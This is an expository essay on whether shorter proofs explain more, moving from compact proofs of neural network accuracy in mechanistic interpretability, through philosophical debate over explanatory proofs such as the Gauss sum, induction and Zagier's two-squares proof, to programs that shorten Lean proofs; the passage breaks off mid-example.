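# Do shorter proofs explain more? Proof length as a measure of understanding, in mathematics and in neural networks

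## What it means to prove that a model works, and how the proof is measured

A mathematical proof establishes that a statement is true. Some proofs also show why it is true, and mathematicians distinguish these explanatory proofs from the rest, as D'Alessandro notes in *Explanation in Mathematics*. The distinction goes back at least to Aristotle, who separated demonstrations that something is so from demonstrations of why it is so, according to *mathematical explanation*, an entry in the online philosophy index PhilPapers. Philosophers still disagree about what makes a proof explanatory, but many mathematicians use the rule of thumb that shorter proofs offer more insight.

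In 2024 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for ways to verify how neural networks will behave, applied the rule of thumb to these networks. Researchers funded by ARC had proved, in several ways and at very different lengths, that a small network gets most of its answers right. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, ARC wrote that shorter proofs "better explain" the network's high accuracy, and likened this to the mathematicians' intuition. ARC doubted that the method would carry over to large networks and was already working on estimates that fall short of proof, so it was not simply promoting work it had funded.

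The remark contains three claims: that understanding a network makes short proofs about it possible, that a short proof gives understanding to whoever has it, and that a proof's length can measure how much understanding there is. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, whose proofs ARC had in mind, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) write that shorter proofs "seem to require and provide more mechanistic understanding". *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a later paper in the same line of work, adds the third claim, that length can measure understanding, because better understanding leads to shorter proofs.

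One of these claims can hold while another fails. A researcher might use a deep understanding of a network to write a proof so terse that nobody else learns anything from it. A computer search might find a short proof that no person understands. Even if understanding and short proofs usually go together, length would be a poor measure of understanding if two proofs of the same length could contain very different amounts of it. Jason Gross, the paper's first author, made a stronger claim to Filan in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, saying that finding proofs of reasonable size is "understanding-complete". He adapted the term from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if a method for solving it would also solve every other problem in the class.

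### The theorem

A neural network is a long calculation that combines input numbers, such as the pixel values of a picture or codes for words, with a large store of other numbers, called weights, to produce an answer. A training program sets the weights by running the network on many examples and shifting the weights a little each time towards values that would have given better answers. A network with its weights fixed is called a model. Training produces weights that work, but no description of the method they carry out. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover that method from the weights, and an account of it is called a mechanistic interpretation.

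The accuracy of a model over a set of inputs is the share of them that it answers correctly. Engineers normally estimate it from a sample. A few thousand inputs give a good idea of the average, but they can miss a rare kind of input on which the model always fails. The theorems of Gross and colleagues cover every input in the set, and they all have the form

accuracy of M ≥ b

where M is the model and b, the bound, is a number such as 0.95. In words: this model, with these weights, is right on at least 95 per cent of all the inputs.

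Such a theorem does not show which inputs make up the other 5 per cent. Filan said to Gross that an average is of little use to someone worried about rare disasters. Gross answered that the proofs divide the inputs into cases and bound each case separately, so one can give the dangerous cases any weight without changing the method. He conceded that the bounds might then be much worse.

### A program, an argument and a record

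The core of the proof is a program, C, which takes the weights of a model and returns a number. With it comes a mathematical argument, Q, that the number never overstates the accuracy, whatever weights C receives:

for every model M′, C(M′) ≤ accuracy of M′

Q doesn't refer to any particular model. To prove something about one model, someone runs C on its weights and records every step. If C returns 0.95, the record and Q together prove that the model's accuracy is at least 0.95. Gross told Filan that his group wrote C as computer code and Q with pen and paper, although a proof assistant (software that checks proofs step by step) could handle both.

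A made-up model, small enough to follow by hand, shows how little work C can need. Its inputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 999, and it should answer "yes" to 500 and above and "no" to the rest. It computes the score w × input + c, where w and c are its two weights, and answers "yes" if the score is above zero. Suppose training produces w = 2 and c = −1021. The answer then changes from "no" to "yes" between 510 and 511, so the model is wrong on the eleven inputs from 500 to 510, and its accuracy is 98.9 per cent.

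One could find this out by running the model a thousand times. A faster C tests only whether w is positive, whether the score at 499 is zero or less, and whether the score at 520 is above zero. If all three hold, C returns 0.98; otherwise it returns 0. The argument Q is short. When w is positive, the score rises with the input. So if the score is zero or less at 499, the model answers "no" for every input up to 499, and if the score is positive at 520, it answers "yes" from there to 999. That makes at least 500 + 480 = 980 correct answers in 1,000. When a test fails, C returns 0, and no model's accuracy is lower than that. For the weights above, the scores are −23 and 19, so the tests pass, and two runs of the model are enough to prove an accuracy of at least 98 per cent.

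Because of the tests, a mistaken interpretation can't make the theorem false. Someone who wrongly believed that the score rises, in a model where w is negative, would get a bound of 0, which is true but useless. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes the general version of this device, a program called a verifier that takes the model's weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound on the model's performance. The bound is valid even if the explanation is false.

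The program that uses less compute misses some of the model's accuracy because it assumes the worst case for inputs it has not checked. It counts all twenty inputs from 500 to 519 as wrong, although the model gets nine of them right. Gross and colleagues compare this with a common interpretability experiment, in which researchers disable the parts of a network that are unimportant according to an explanation and see whether the behaviour persists. A proof in effect sets those parts to the most damaging values they could take.

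### What counts towards the length

The full proof consists of Q and the record of C running. Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by the record alone, leaving out Q because any reasonable argument is far shorter than a real network's list of weights. They estimate that length in floating-point operations, the single steps of arithmetic a computer performs, and work out how fast it grows as the model and its inputs get larger.

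Counting the lines of the argument instead of timing C would be misleading, as the brute-force proof shows. In this proof, C runs the model on every input and returns the share of right answers. C takes longer to run than in the other proofs, but the argument Q is the shortest, at one line, because the share of right answers is the accuracy by definition.

Proof length also depends on the formal system. In some systems, a short proof can require a long calculation to check. The paper therefore uses length only for systems where checking time grows in proportion to it. For other systems, it would count the steps of the check instead. Q assumes exact real numbers, but the computer that runs C rounds them, a gap the paper leaves to later work.

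The count leaves out the time people spend finding a proof. In the made-up example, somebody had to come up with the number 520. Someone more patient could find that the answer changes at 511 and put that number into C instead. The bound would rise to 0.989, the exact accuracy, and the check would still take two runs. Gross and colleagues apply the same rule to singular value decomposition, a standard method of splitting a table of numbers into simple parts ordered by size. They count only the work of confirming that the parts have the right form and multiply back to the original table.

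Leaving out the search makes sense because a measure that included it would also depend on the investigator's speed, luck and computing budget. But without it, a program that found 511 by blind search would score the same as a person who worked it out from the weights, so a short proof alone is not evidence that anyone understood anything while finding it.

### Length against tightness

If proofs were judged by length alone, the best would be the empty proof. It is enough to establish that a model's accuracy is at least 0 per cent, because this is true of every network, good or bad, and requires no computation to prove. Such a bound is vacuous, and a bound of a tiny fraction of a per cent is vacuous in practice.

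Judging a proof therefore requires a second number, its tightness, which is the bound divided by the true accuracy. The empty proof has a tightness of 0 and the brute-force proof a tightness of 1. The two-run proof of the made-up model, with 520 in the program, has a tightness of 0.98 / 0.989, or about 0.99.

Tightness alone cannot measure understanding either, because a brute-force proof would always score best. Gross told Filan that causal scrubbing has the same problem. This test randomises whatever is irrelevant according to an explanation and checks whether the network still behaves as before, so an explanation that consists of the whole network passes perfectly.

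Brute force also soon becomes impossible. The network that ARC wrote about picks the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, so it has 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and each additional number multiplies that total by 64. For twenty numbers, Gross and colleagues estimate that the brute-force proof would take roughly 2¹⁴⁸ operations, about 2⁷⁰ times as many as it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Even where brute force is feasible, it is the clearest example of a proof that establishes a result without explaining it. After a thousand runs of the made-up model, a reader knows that 989 answers are right but not why they are right.

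A proof between the empty one and the brute-force one can run the model on some of the inputs and count the rest as wrong, which takes no insight. If the made-up model is run on 100 inputs that it gets right and the other 900 are counted as wrong, the bound is 10 per cent. With 500 such inputs it is 50 per cent. (Picking out inputs that the model gets right is part of the search for a proof, so it is not counted.) The bound rises in a straight line with the number of runs until it reaches the true accuracy, here after 989 runs, and then stays flat. Gross described this line to Filan as the baseline for a proof with no understanding in it, and his group hypothesised that a mechanistic interpretation would beat it. It does in the made-up case, where two runs prove an accuracy of at least 0.2 per cent on the baseline, and the same two runs prove at least 98 per cent once Q adds that the score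 rises with the input.

For real networks, though, a shorter proof usually gives a looser bound. If we plot all the known proofs about a model by length and bound, then remove every proof that another beats on one measure and at least equals on the other, the remaining proofs form the trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier. Along this curve, a shorter proof always has a looser bound. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, a good explanation shifts the whole curve outwards, so that a proof of the same length gives a tighter bound, or the same bound takes a shorter proof. ARC also has this in mind when it attributes insight to "shorter proofs with tighter bounds". Its claim would be much weaker without the condition about bounds, because the empty proof would then count as the most insightful.

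If one explanation leads to a shorter proof and another to a tighter bound, both can lie on the curve, and the curve does not rank them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat the work needed to check a proof as a measure of an explanation's simplicity, but they call the right measure of simplicity an open question. It is also unclear how much the curve could improve. Gross told Filan that much of the space between the known proofs and a perfect score is probably out of reach of any proof. A disappointing curve may therefore mean that the network is poorly understood, or that nobody could prove much more about it with proofs of that length.

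## The sum of the first n numbers: why a shorter proof seems to explain more

The sum 1 + 2 + 3 + … + 100 is a convenient test of mathematicians' rule of thumb that shorter proofs explain more, because anyone can follow both a long and a short proof of the sum's value. The long proof adds the numbers in order: 1 + 2 is 3, 3 + 3 is 6, 6 + 4 is 10, and so on, reaching 5,050 after 99 additions.

The short proof usually goes under the name of the German mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss. Write the numbers from 1 to 100 in a row, and under them the same numbers in reverse:

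1 + 2 + 3 + … + 99 + 100

100 + 99 + 98 + … + 2 + 1

Every column adds up to 101. There are 100 columns, so the two rows together add up to 100 × 101 = 10,100. That counts each number twice, so the sum is half of that, 5,050. This method takes one addition, one multiplication and one halving instead of 99 additions.

The columns agree for a reason. From one column to the next, the upper number rises by 1 and the lower number falls by 1, so their total stays the same. Nothing in this depends on stopping at 100. With n numbers there are n columns, each with a total of n + 1, and therefore

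1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

For the first million numbers, the pairing still takes three operations, while adding them in order takes 999,999.

This example is the best case for the intuition that short proofs explain. Doing all 99 additions shows that the total is 5,050, but finding the sum of the first 200 numbers that way would take another hundred additions. The pairing argument gives that sum too, along with the sum for every other n. A proof becomes short when one step replaces many, which is possible only if the cases share some structure that makes the step valid for all of them. When people ask why a result holds, they usually want to hear about that shared structure. The made-up model in the previous section also had such a structure. Its score rose with the input, so two runs were enough to settle 980 cases.

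D'Alessandro illustrates the opposite situation with metals. If you ask why metals conduct electricity, it doesn't help to hear that gold, silver and copper do. He quotes the philosopher Mark Colyvan, who complains that proofs by cases often give a different reason in each case, so the theorem seems to hold by accident.

But a proof can also be short for reasons unrelated to shared structure. Iemhoff (2017) points out in *Remarks on Simple Proofs* that one could add any proven theorem to the axioms, which would make its proof trivial. She rules this out by considering only theories whose axioms are evidently true and strong enough for almost all of mathematics. Even so, a proof's length depends on what the theory starts with, so comparing two lengths means little unless both proofs belong to the same system.

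### The same theorem by induction

Another short proof of the formula uses induction. A proof by induction shows that a statement holds for 1, and that whenever it holds for a number k, it also holds for k + 1. The statement then holds for 2 because it holds for 1, for 3 because it holds for 2, and so on.

For n = 1, the sum is 1, and 1 × 2/2 = 1, so the formula is right. Suppose it is right for k. Then the sum of the first k + 1 numbers is

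k(k + 1)/2 + (k + 1) = (k + 1)(k + 2)/2

which is what the formula gives for k + 1. So it is right for every n.

Written out, the induction is about as long as the pairing, and it is just as general, but many people think it explains less. If they are right, length probably isn't the reason. *Why proofs by mathematical induction are generally not explanatory* (Lange, 2009) collects opinions on both sides. Gila Hanna wrote that the induction fails to show why the sum is n(n + 1)/2, and Johannes Hafner and Paolo Mancosu found it "very counterintuitive" to call the proof explanatory. D'Alessandro reports that Hanna and the philosopher Mark Steiner both compared the induction with a picture proof made of dots and concluded that only the picture explains. Such a picture can show the pairing. Rows of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n dots make a staircase, and two of these staircases fit together into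 a rectangle of n by n + 1 dots.

A likely reason for the complaint is that the induction can't begin without the formula. The algebra then confirms that the formula grows by k + 1 when k + 1 is added to the sum, but it doesn't show where the formula came from. The pairing shows where each part comes from. There are n columns, each adds up to n + 1, and the total is halved because every number appears in both rows.

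Philip Kitcher and James Robert Brown took the other side. Brown argued that the step from n to n + 1 characterises the natural numbers better than any other feature, so the induction explains more than a picture does. D'Alessandro replies that the force of this argument is unclear without a good theory of how characterising something relates to explaining it.

Iemhoff notes that Gauss's proof relies on several unstated facts about addition and multiplication. A fully formal version would have to show, for every n, that reversing the terms of a sum doesn't change its value, that two sums can be added column by column, and that n copies of n + 1 add up to n(n + 1). In formal arithmetic, each of these needs its own induction. Written out in full, the pairing is therefore probably the longer proof, although more people find it illuminating. Cain (2018), in *Visual thinking and simplicity in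 proof*, similarly suspects that a trained reader of a picture proof of this sum may be carrying out an induction without noticing.

### Lange's circle

Lange wanted to replace the exchange of intuitions with an argument. He assumes little about explanation, chiefly that the premises of an explanatory proof help to explain its conclusion and that explanations are never circular, so if one fact helps to explain another, the second can't help to explain the first.

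An induction, he observes, need not start from 1. It could start from 5, where the sum is 15 and the formula gives 5 × 6/2 = 15. The step upwards is the same as before. A step downwards is also necessary: if the formula is right for some k above 1, then the sum of the first k − 1 numbers is

k(k + 1)/2 − k = k(k − 1)/2

so it is right for k − 1 too. The upward steps lead from 5 to 6, 7 and beyond, and the downward steps lead to 4, 3, 2 and 1.

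Lange sees no difference between this proof and the ordinary one except where they start, so if either explains the formula, both do. The ordinary proof would then use the case of 1 to explain all the others, including 5, while the new proof would use the case of 5 to explain 1. Explanations can't run in a circle, so neither proof explains the formula. Since almost any induction allows the same change of starting point, Lange concludes that inductions in general don't explain. The number 1 is usually the easiest place to start, but that doesn't make it the reason the formula holds for 5. He allows an exception for philosophers who believe that 1 is more fundamental than the other numbers and somehow makes them up.

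If Lange is right, length is a poor guide to how much these proofs explain. The ordinary induction is shorter than the induction from 5 but explains no more, and it is about as short as the pairing proof, which many people do find explanatory.

Lange's critics dispute different steps of the argument. Baker (2010), in *Mathematical induction and explanation*, denies that the two inductions are equally explanatory. He grants that the proof from 5 is longer but gives this no weight, because he finds it plausible that the number of symbols in a proof has no particular correlation with how well it explains. He thinks it matters more that the proof from 5 divides the numbers into more separate cases. To show why this counts against a proof, he uses Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Checking the 98 even numbers from 4 to 198 one at a time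 proves the conjecture for all even numbers below 200 but does not explain why it holds for them.

Baker also argues that the proof from 5 contains a superfluous part. Every induction needs a starting case and an upward step, and ordinary induction has only these. An induction that starts from 2 also needs a downward step to reach 1, and one that goes up in twos needs a second starting case. Philosophers of science illustrate the problem with superfluous parts using the stock example of salt dissolving in water that someone has put a hex on. The hex doesn't help explain why the salt dissolves.

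Extra cases and superfluous steps both make a proof longer. This may be why shorter proofs so often seem better, even if Baker is right that length itself is irrelevant. In his reply to Lange, Baker gives reasons why the proof from 5 might fail to explain the result even if the ordinary induction does, but he does not claim to have shown that any induction is explanatory. He says that would require a worked-out theory of mathematical explanation.

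Hoeltje, Schnieder and Steinberg (2013), in *Explanation by induction?*, find a hidden premise in Lange's argument. Lange moves from "the case of 1 helps to explain why the formula holds for every n" to "the case of 1 helps to explain why it holds for 5". This step works only if a general truth explains its instances, and they argue that the instances explain the general truth instead. "Ann and Bob are at home" is true because Ann is at home and because Bob is. A statement about every n resembles a very long "and" statement, so its instances explain it in the same way. The cases of 1 and 5 can then both help to explain the formula without explaining each other, so there is no circle.

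Lange had defended his premise that a general formula explains its instances by pointing to physics, where Coulomb's law seems to explain the strength of particular electric fields. Hoeltje and colleagues answer that the particular case may be explained by the fact that the regularity is a law, rather than by the general statement alone. They also point out that Lange's premise would make the detour through 5 unnecessary. The case of 1 is an instance of the formula, so if the formula explained its instances, the case of 1 could not help to explain the formula. Lange has since denied that he relies on this premise, but according to Hoeltje and colleagues he has not said what he relies on instead.

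If instances explain a general truth, as Hoeltje and colleagues hold, then working through every case gives some explanation too, which is awkward for their view. A brute-force proof would explain a network's accuracy by showing that the network is right on each input in turn. They accept that anyone can easily have this kind of knowledge, but say that it isn't deep. A deeper explanation also requires knowing why each instance holds. An induction can provide that if the proofs of its starting case and its step are themselves explanatory, because a person who knows why the formula holds for 1, and why each case leads to the next, can work out why it holds for 5 or for 5,000.

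The remaining question about the sum is whether the line of algebra in the inductive step explains the formula or only checks it. The two replies to Lange don't settle that, but they show that his argument against all inductive proofs needs more than the premise that explanations can't be circular.

### Three accounts of explanatory proof

Whether that line of algebra explains the result depends on what makes a proof explanatory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Mathematical Explanation* (2023) describes several accounts of this, and none of the three best known uses the number of steps as its criterion.

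In Steiner's 1978 account, an explanatory proof depends on a characterising property of an object or structure in the theorem, one that singles it out within a family of similar ones. If we vary the property, the proof should change with it and yield a new theorem about another member of the family. The pairing proof seems to fit, because it relies on the numbers being evenly spaced and adapts at once to other evenly spaced numbers. In 3 + 7 + 11 + 15 + 19, every column adds up to 22, so the sum is 5 × 22/2 = 55. The induction adapts too, but only after someone has found the new formula. Length plays no direct part in Steiner's account, although a proof that adapts easily saves work on the next theorem. Hafner and Mancosu found a counterexample in real analysis, a proof that mathematicians considered explanatory but that doesn't qualify as explanatory under Steiner's account. D'Alessandro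 reports that philosophers generally consider the account unpromising.

Kitcher ties understanding to the economy of a whole body of knowledge. We understand more when we can derive many conclusions from few patterns of argument, provided the patterns are strict enough that arguments with little in common don't count as the same pattern. A three-line proof that works for only one theorem adds a pattern and may make the whole less economical, while a long proof that follows a familiar pattern adds none. Induction does very well by this standard because one pattern proves an enormous number of theorems, whereas the pairing works only for a narrow class of sums. This agrees with Kitcher's earlier view that inductive proofs explain.

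However, Kitcher did not design his account to classify individual proofs as explanatory or not. When Hafner and Mancosu applied it to three methods of proving theorems in algebra, the results contradicted the judgments of mathematicians who use those methods. A measure that scores one proof at a time could not capture Kitcher's kind of economy, because the same proof may be economical in one theory but not in another.

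Lange (2014), in *Aspects of Mathematical Explanation*, starts from whatever is striking about a theorem. If the theorem has a salient symmetry, for example, a proof explains it by deriving that symmetry from a similar one in the set-up. In his best-known example, a polynomial equation with real coefficients has a solution a + bi, where i is the square root of −1 and b is not zero, and a − bi is then a solution too. Algebraic manipulation can prove this, but it makes the pairs look like a coincidence. Lange prefers to explain them by the fact that the axioms of complex arithmetic stay true if one replaces i with −i throughout. Otávio Bueno and a co-author have questioned whether this feature of the proof is a symmetry.

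Simplicity can also be salient. When a result is strikingly simple, Lange asks for a proof that derives it from a similarly simple feature of the set-up. Such a proof will often be short, but a short calculation that ignores the feature would not count. The striking thing about the sum is arguably that it is half of a simple product, n(n + 1), which the pairing shows as a rectangle. A reader struck by something else, such as the way the total grows, might prefer the proof by induction.

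Length matters more directly in an account by the mathematics education researchers Matthew Inglis and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos, who define explanations by the understanding they produce. They expect an explanatory proof, among other things, to reduce the risk of overloading the reader's working memory. A long proof can overload it, but so can a short one that packs too much into each line.

### Hilbert's cancelled problem

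The hope of finding the simplest proof by counting is much older than the work on neural networks. In 1900 the German mathematician David Hilbert presented a list of open problems to a congress in Paris. The published version has 23, but a century later the historian Rüdiger Thiele found a note about a twenty-fourth in one of Hilbert's notebooks. Kahle and Oitavem (2018) recount in *What is Hilbert’s 24th Problem?* that Hilbert had meant to ask for criteria of simplicity, or for a proof that certain proofs are the simplest possible. He believed that under given conditions there could be only one simplest proof. For elementary geometry, he suggested counting the applications of basic laws, such as a + b = b + a, to decide which proof of Pythagoras's theorem is simplest.

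Nobody knows why Hilbert left the problem out. He mentioned a criterion of simplicity again in a lecture in 1917, but his school never took it up. Kahle and Oitavem doubt that length would be a good criterion. One collector assembled more than 350 proofs of Pythagoras's theorem, and they strongly doubt that anyone would want to call the shortest one the simplest. In their reading, Hilbert cared more about the concepts in a proof than about logical bookkeeping. They add that mathematicians can often tell which of two proofs is simpler, but that no general criterion has emerged from the examples so far.

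Part of the difficulty is that "simple" has several meanings. Cain borrows the philosopher Michael Detlefsen's distinction between proofs that are simple to check and proofs that are simple to discover, and adds proofs that make it simple to understand why the theorem holds. Even for the sum, a proof can be simple in one of these ways and not in another. Adding the numbers from 1 to 100 takes no ingenuity, and each step is easy to check, but the reader gains no insight. The pairing takes a clever idea to discover, but is then easy to check and understand. The induction is easy to check, and routine to discover once one has the formula, but philosophers disagree about whether it explains why the formula holds.

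Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof about a neural network by the work needed to check it, and the question at issue is whether that length also tracks understanding. Cain doesn't use length. He says that lengths are hard to compare when proofs belong to different formal systems, and harder still when some of the steps are pictures. He does follow another of Hilbert's suggestions, to explore the area between two proofs of the same theorem. For a theorem about ways of splitting a number into parts, he found a proof that lies between one with pictures and one without, and it is less simple than either.

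Iemhoff gives an example of a theorem whose short proofs can't be simple, if a simple proof uses only ideas close to those in the theorem. The pigeonhole principle says that if n + 1 pigeons occupy n holes, some hole contains more than one pigeon. For any particular n, one can write this in propositional logic, a language that joins plain statements with words like "and", "or" and "not" and has no numbers. Proofs that stay close to the principle grow exponentially with n. The logician Sam Buss found much shorter ones, whose length grows only as a power of n, by expressing counting in this language. Iemhoff describes these shorter proofs as complicated, although the idea they encode, that there are more pigeons than holes, is easy to grasp.

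## Proofs made as short as possible: the two-squares theorem and machine-shortened proofs

If shorter proofs explain more, the shortest proof of a theorem should be good at explaining why it holds. The two-squares theorem, which Pierre de Fermat stated in the seventeenth century, is a suitable test case. It states that every prime one more than a multiple of 4 is a sum of two squares. For example, 5 = 1² + 2², 13 = 3² + 2² and 29 = 5² + 2². Leonhard Euler published the first proof about a century later, and in 1990 the number theorist Don Zagier published a one-sentence proof.

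### Zagier's sentence

Let p be a prime of this kind. The proof considers every triple (x, y, z) of positive whole numbers for which

x² + 4yz = p

There are only finitely many of these triples. If one has y = z, then p = x² + (2y)², a sum of two squares, so it is enough to show that such a triple exists. Swapping y and z in any triple gives a triple in the set, and swapping again restores the original. The swap therefore pairs up the triples, except those with y = z, which it leaves unchanged. If the total number of triples is odd, they can't all be in pairs, so at least one must have y = z.

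To show that the total is odd, Zagier uses a different map, which also undoes itself on a second application. It sends (x, y, z) to

(x + 2z, z, y − x − z) if x < y − z

(2y − x, y, x − y + z) if y − z < x < 2y

(x − 2y, x − y + z, y) if x > 2y

A little algebra shows that the new triple satisfies the same equation. The borderline cases x = y − z and x = 2y never arise, because they would make p equal to (y + z)² and 4y(y + z) respectively, and neither is prime. The top and bottom formulas always change x, so only the middle one can leave a triple fixed, and it does so only when x = y. Then p = x(x + 4z), and since p is prime, x must be 1. The only fixed triple is therefore (1, 1, (p − 1)/4), whose last entry is a whole number because p is one more than a multiple of 4. All the other triples form pairs, so the total number of triples is odd.

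For p = 13 there are three triples: (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). Zagier's map fixes (1, 1, 3) and exchanges (1, 3, 1) with (3, 1, 1). Swapping y and z fixes (3, 1, 1), so 13 = 3² + 4 × 1 × 1 = 3² + 2².

A reader who has followed all this knows that the theorem is true because the number of triples is odd. But the oddness rests on three formulas, and the proof doesn't explain what they do. Zagier's published sentence is shorter than the explanation above because he left the checks to the reader, including that the map undoes itself. For a large prime, the argument proves that a triple with y = z exists without showing how to find it.

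A few extra lines fix that last problem. If we start at (1, 1, 3) and apply the two maps in turn, the swap leads to (1, 3, 1), Zagier's map leads from there to (3, 1, 1), and the next swap changes nothing. For any prime of this kind, such a walk can stop only at a triple that one of the maps fixes. It can't run in a circle, because both maps are reversible and Zagier's map fixes only the starting triple. So the walk always ends at a triple with y = z. The starting triple is easy to write down for every such prime, and the walk connects it to the sum of two squares, which Zagier's sentence doesn't do.

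In 1949, the mathematician George Pólya complained about proof steps that are correct but baffling. His example, which Morris (2020) recounts in *Motivated proofs*, was a proof of Carleman's inequality, a result about sums of geometric means. The proof opens by defining an auxiliary sequence of numbers, after which every step is easy to check. Pólya imagined a reader objecting that the sequence "pops up from nowhere". He explained it by describing what happens without it. The natural first attempt replaces each geometric mean with an ordinary average, which is never smaller. But when the numbers are very unequal, the average is much too large, and the attempt fails because the resulting sum is infinite. The auxiliary sequence makes the numbers more nearly equal.

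Morris calls a proof motivated if mathematicians can identify what each step is for and where it could reasonably have come from. For most readers, Zagier's map meets neither condition. Whether a proof is motivated depends on the reader's background, though, and someone who knows Roger Heath-Brown's older proof, which Zagier was simplifying, may find the map less mysterious.

### Windmills and Gaussian integers

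A later picture shows where Zagier's map comes from, as Pólya did for the auxiliary sequence. It consists of a square with side x and four y by z rectangles, one attached to each side like the sails of a windmill. Each sail starts at a corner of the square, runs a distance y along the side (past the next corner if y is larger than x) and sticks out by z. The windmill's area is x² + 4yz, which is p. In most cases, the windmill's outline can be divided into a central square and four equal sails in two ways, and Zagier's map switches between them.

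With p = 13, the triple (1, 3, 1) is a 1 by 1 square with four sails, each 3 long and 1 wide. A 3 by 3 square with a unit square attached to each side, which is the triple (3, 1, 1), has the same outline. The triple (1, 1, 3) is a plain cross, and only one square fits in the middle of it. A cross with arms as wide as its centre has area x(x + 4z), so if the area is prime, the centre must be a unit square. The three formulas give the change in measurements for different shapes of outline. This version needs a diagram and several paragraphs, none of which are logically necessary, because Zagier's sentence was already a proof.

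Even with the windmills, it may seem like luck that primes have anything to do with sums of two squares. Many mathematicians find a longer proof more revealing. It uses the Gaussian integers, which are the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. Among these numbers a sum of two squares can be factorised:

a² + b² = (a + bi)(a − bi)

So p, which has no proper factors among the ordinary whole numbers, is a sum of two squares exactly when it has proper factors among the Gaussian integers.

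If a prime p is one more than a multiple of 4, there is a whole number m for which m² + 1 is a multiple of p. This needs its own proof, but for p = 13, m can be 5, since 5² + 1 = 26. Among the Gaussian integers, m² + 1 factorises as (m + i)(m − i). p divides this product but neither factor, because m/p ± i/p is not a Gaussian integer. Gaussian integers factorise into primes in only one way, as whole numbers do, so a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors. Therefore p is not prime among the Gaussian integers. The size of a + bi is defined as a² + b², and the size of a product is the product of the sizes. Since p has size p², it must be the product of two factors of size p. If one of them is a + bi, then p = a² + b². For 13, the factors are 3 + 2i and 3 − 2i, which give 13 = 3² + 2².

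This proof helps with other questions too. Multiplying Gaussian integers shows that the product of two sums of two squares is also a sum of two squares. For example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i, so 5 × 13 = 65 = 4² + 7². Replacing i with the square root of −2 leads to a similar theorem about primes of the form a² + 2b², such as 11 and 17. On Steiner's account, an explanatory proof must be adaptable in this way. But this proof relies on the theorem that Gaussian integers factorise in only one way, and including a proof of that theorem makes it many times longer than Zagier's.

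Jevtić, Kostić and Maksimović (2024), in *Reflecting on beauty*, distinguish a proof's elegance, which is its effectiveness in verifying the theorem, from its depth, which comes from general ideas that reveal why the theorem holds. By that division, Zagier's proof is very elegant and the Gaussian proof is deeper. But in several of their examples the two qualities go together. They find that a proof of Pythagoras's theorem that rearranges four triangles is both easier to follow and deeper than one that relies on an auxiliary construction. The rule of thumb about short proofs may well hold for proofs like these and fail for a proof that someone has made as short as possible.

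### A proof in one line

In 1644 Marin Mersenne claimed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime. Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that it isn't, by a method that does not produce any factors. The American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole presented the factors in 1903:

2⁶⁷ − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

According to a well-known story, he silently worked out both sides on a blackboard, and later said that the search had taken him "three years of Sundays". Checking the equation takes a patient person less than an hour.

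This is arguably a complete explanation. A composite number is a product of two smaller numbers, and Cole's line gives both. Similarly, if someone asks why the house isn't empty, "Ann is at home" is a good answer.

Someone who asks why 2⁶⁷ − 1 is composite may also want to know why it differs from 2⁶¹ − 1, which is prime. When the exponent is composite, there is a general reason why the number is too, because a factor of the exponent gives a factor of the number. For example, 2⁶⁹ − 1 is divisible by 2³ − 1 = 7 because 69 is divisible by 3. But 67 is prime, so this reason doesn't apply. Number theory does show that any prime factor of 2⁶⁷ − 1 must be one more than a multiple of 67, as 193,707,721 is, but it doesn't give a general reason why one of these candidates divides 2⁶⁷ − 1 while 2⁶¹ − 1 is prime.

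There may be no such reason, in which case Cole's line explains as much as anything could. But its shortness still isn't evidence of insight, because every composite number has a proof of this form, whether or not its factors follow a pattern.

### Programs that shorten proofs

Zagier's and Cole's proofs are single cases. Programs that shorten hundreds of proofs offer a broader test of what happens when the goal is a short proof. These programs work on proofs in Lean, a proof assistant in which the author writes commands called tactics. Some tactics carry out a single step, and others start an automatic search. Lean expands the tactics into a fully detailed proof and checks it.

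Language models can now write such proofs, but developers often train them with a reward for correctness alone, and their proofs tend to be longer than necessary. One model's proof of the first problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad ran to 4,357 lines. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small language model to shorten such proofs. In one version of the training, the model proposed four rewrites of each proof, Lean rejected the incorrect ones, and the model then learned from the shortest correct rewrites that cut at least a fifth of the length. In another version, the model received a reward equal to the fraction it had cut, or zero if the rewrite was incorrect. To shorten a new proof, the system first deletes tactics that do nothing. It then generates many rewrites, keeps the shortest correct one and starts again from there.

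Gu and colleagues measure length in tokens, such as names, numbers and operators. They ignore comments and line breaks, and a long name counts the same as a short one. After eight rounds, 194 proofs from miniF2F, a collection of competition problems, had shrunk from an average of 334 tokens to 75. The average cut per proof was 88 per cent. The average cut was 57 per cent for 75 harder proofs from PutnamBench, which is based on an undergraduate competition, and four proofs of olympiad problems lost about half their length.

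In *Lean Refactor*, Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026) cut the same two collections by 88 and 70 per cent. They gave an existing model access to 9,237 rewriting strategies, extracted from pairs of long and short proofs, rather than training a model to do the rewriting.

Much of what such programs remove is waste. *LeanPolish* (Bourigault, 2026) describes a fixed-rule program that deletes unused steps, merges repeated ones and tries simpler tactics. It removed 19.7 per cent of the tokens from machine-written miniF2F proofs, but only 0.27 per cent from a sample of Mathlib, Lean's main library, which people wrote. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compares Mathlib with 96 projects from OpenAI's library of machine-written mathematics. An intermediate claim normally shortens a proof because later steps can reuse it, but intermediate claims lengthened 40 per cent of OpenAI's proofs,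 compared with 13 per cent of Mathlib's.

A claim that saves no steps can still help a reader, though. One miniF2F problem gives three equations,

3a + b + c = −3

a + 3b + c = 9

a + b + 3c = 19

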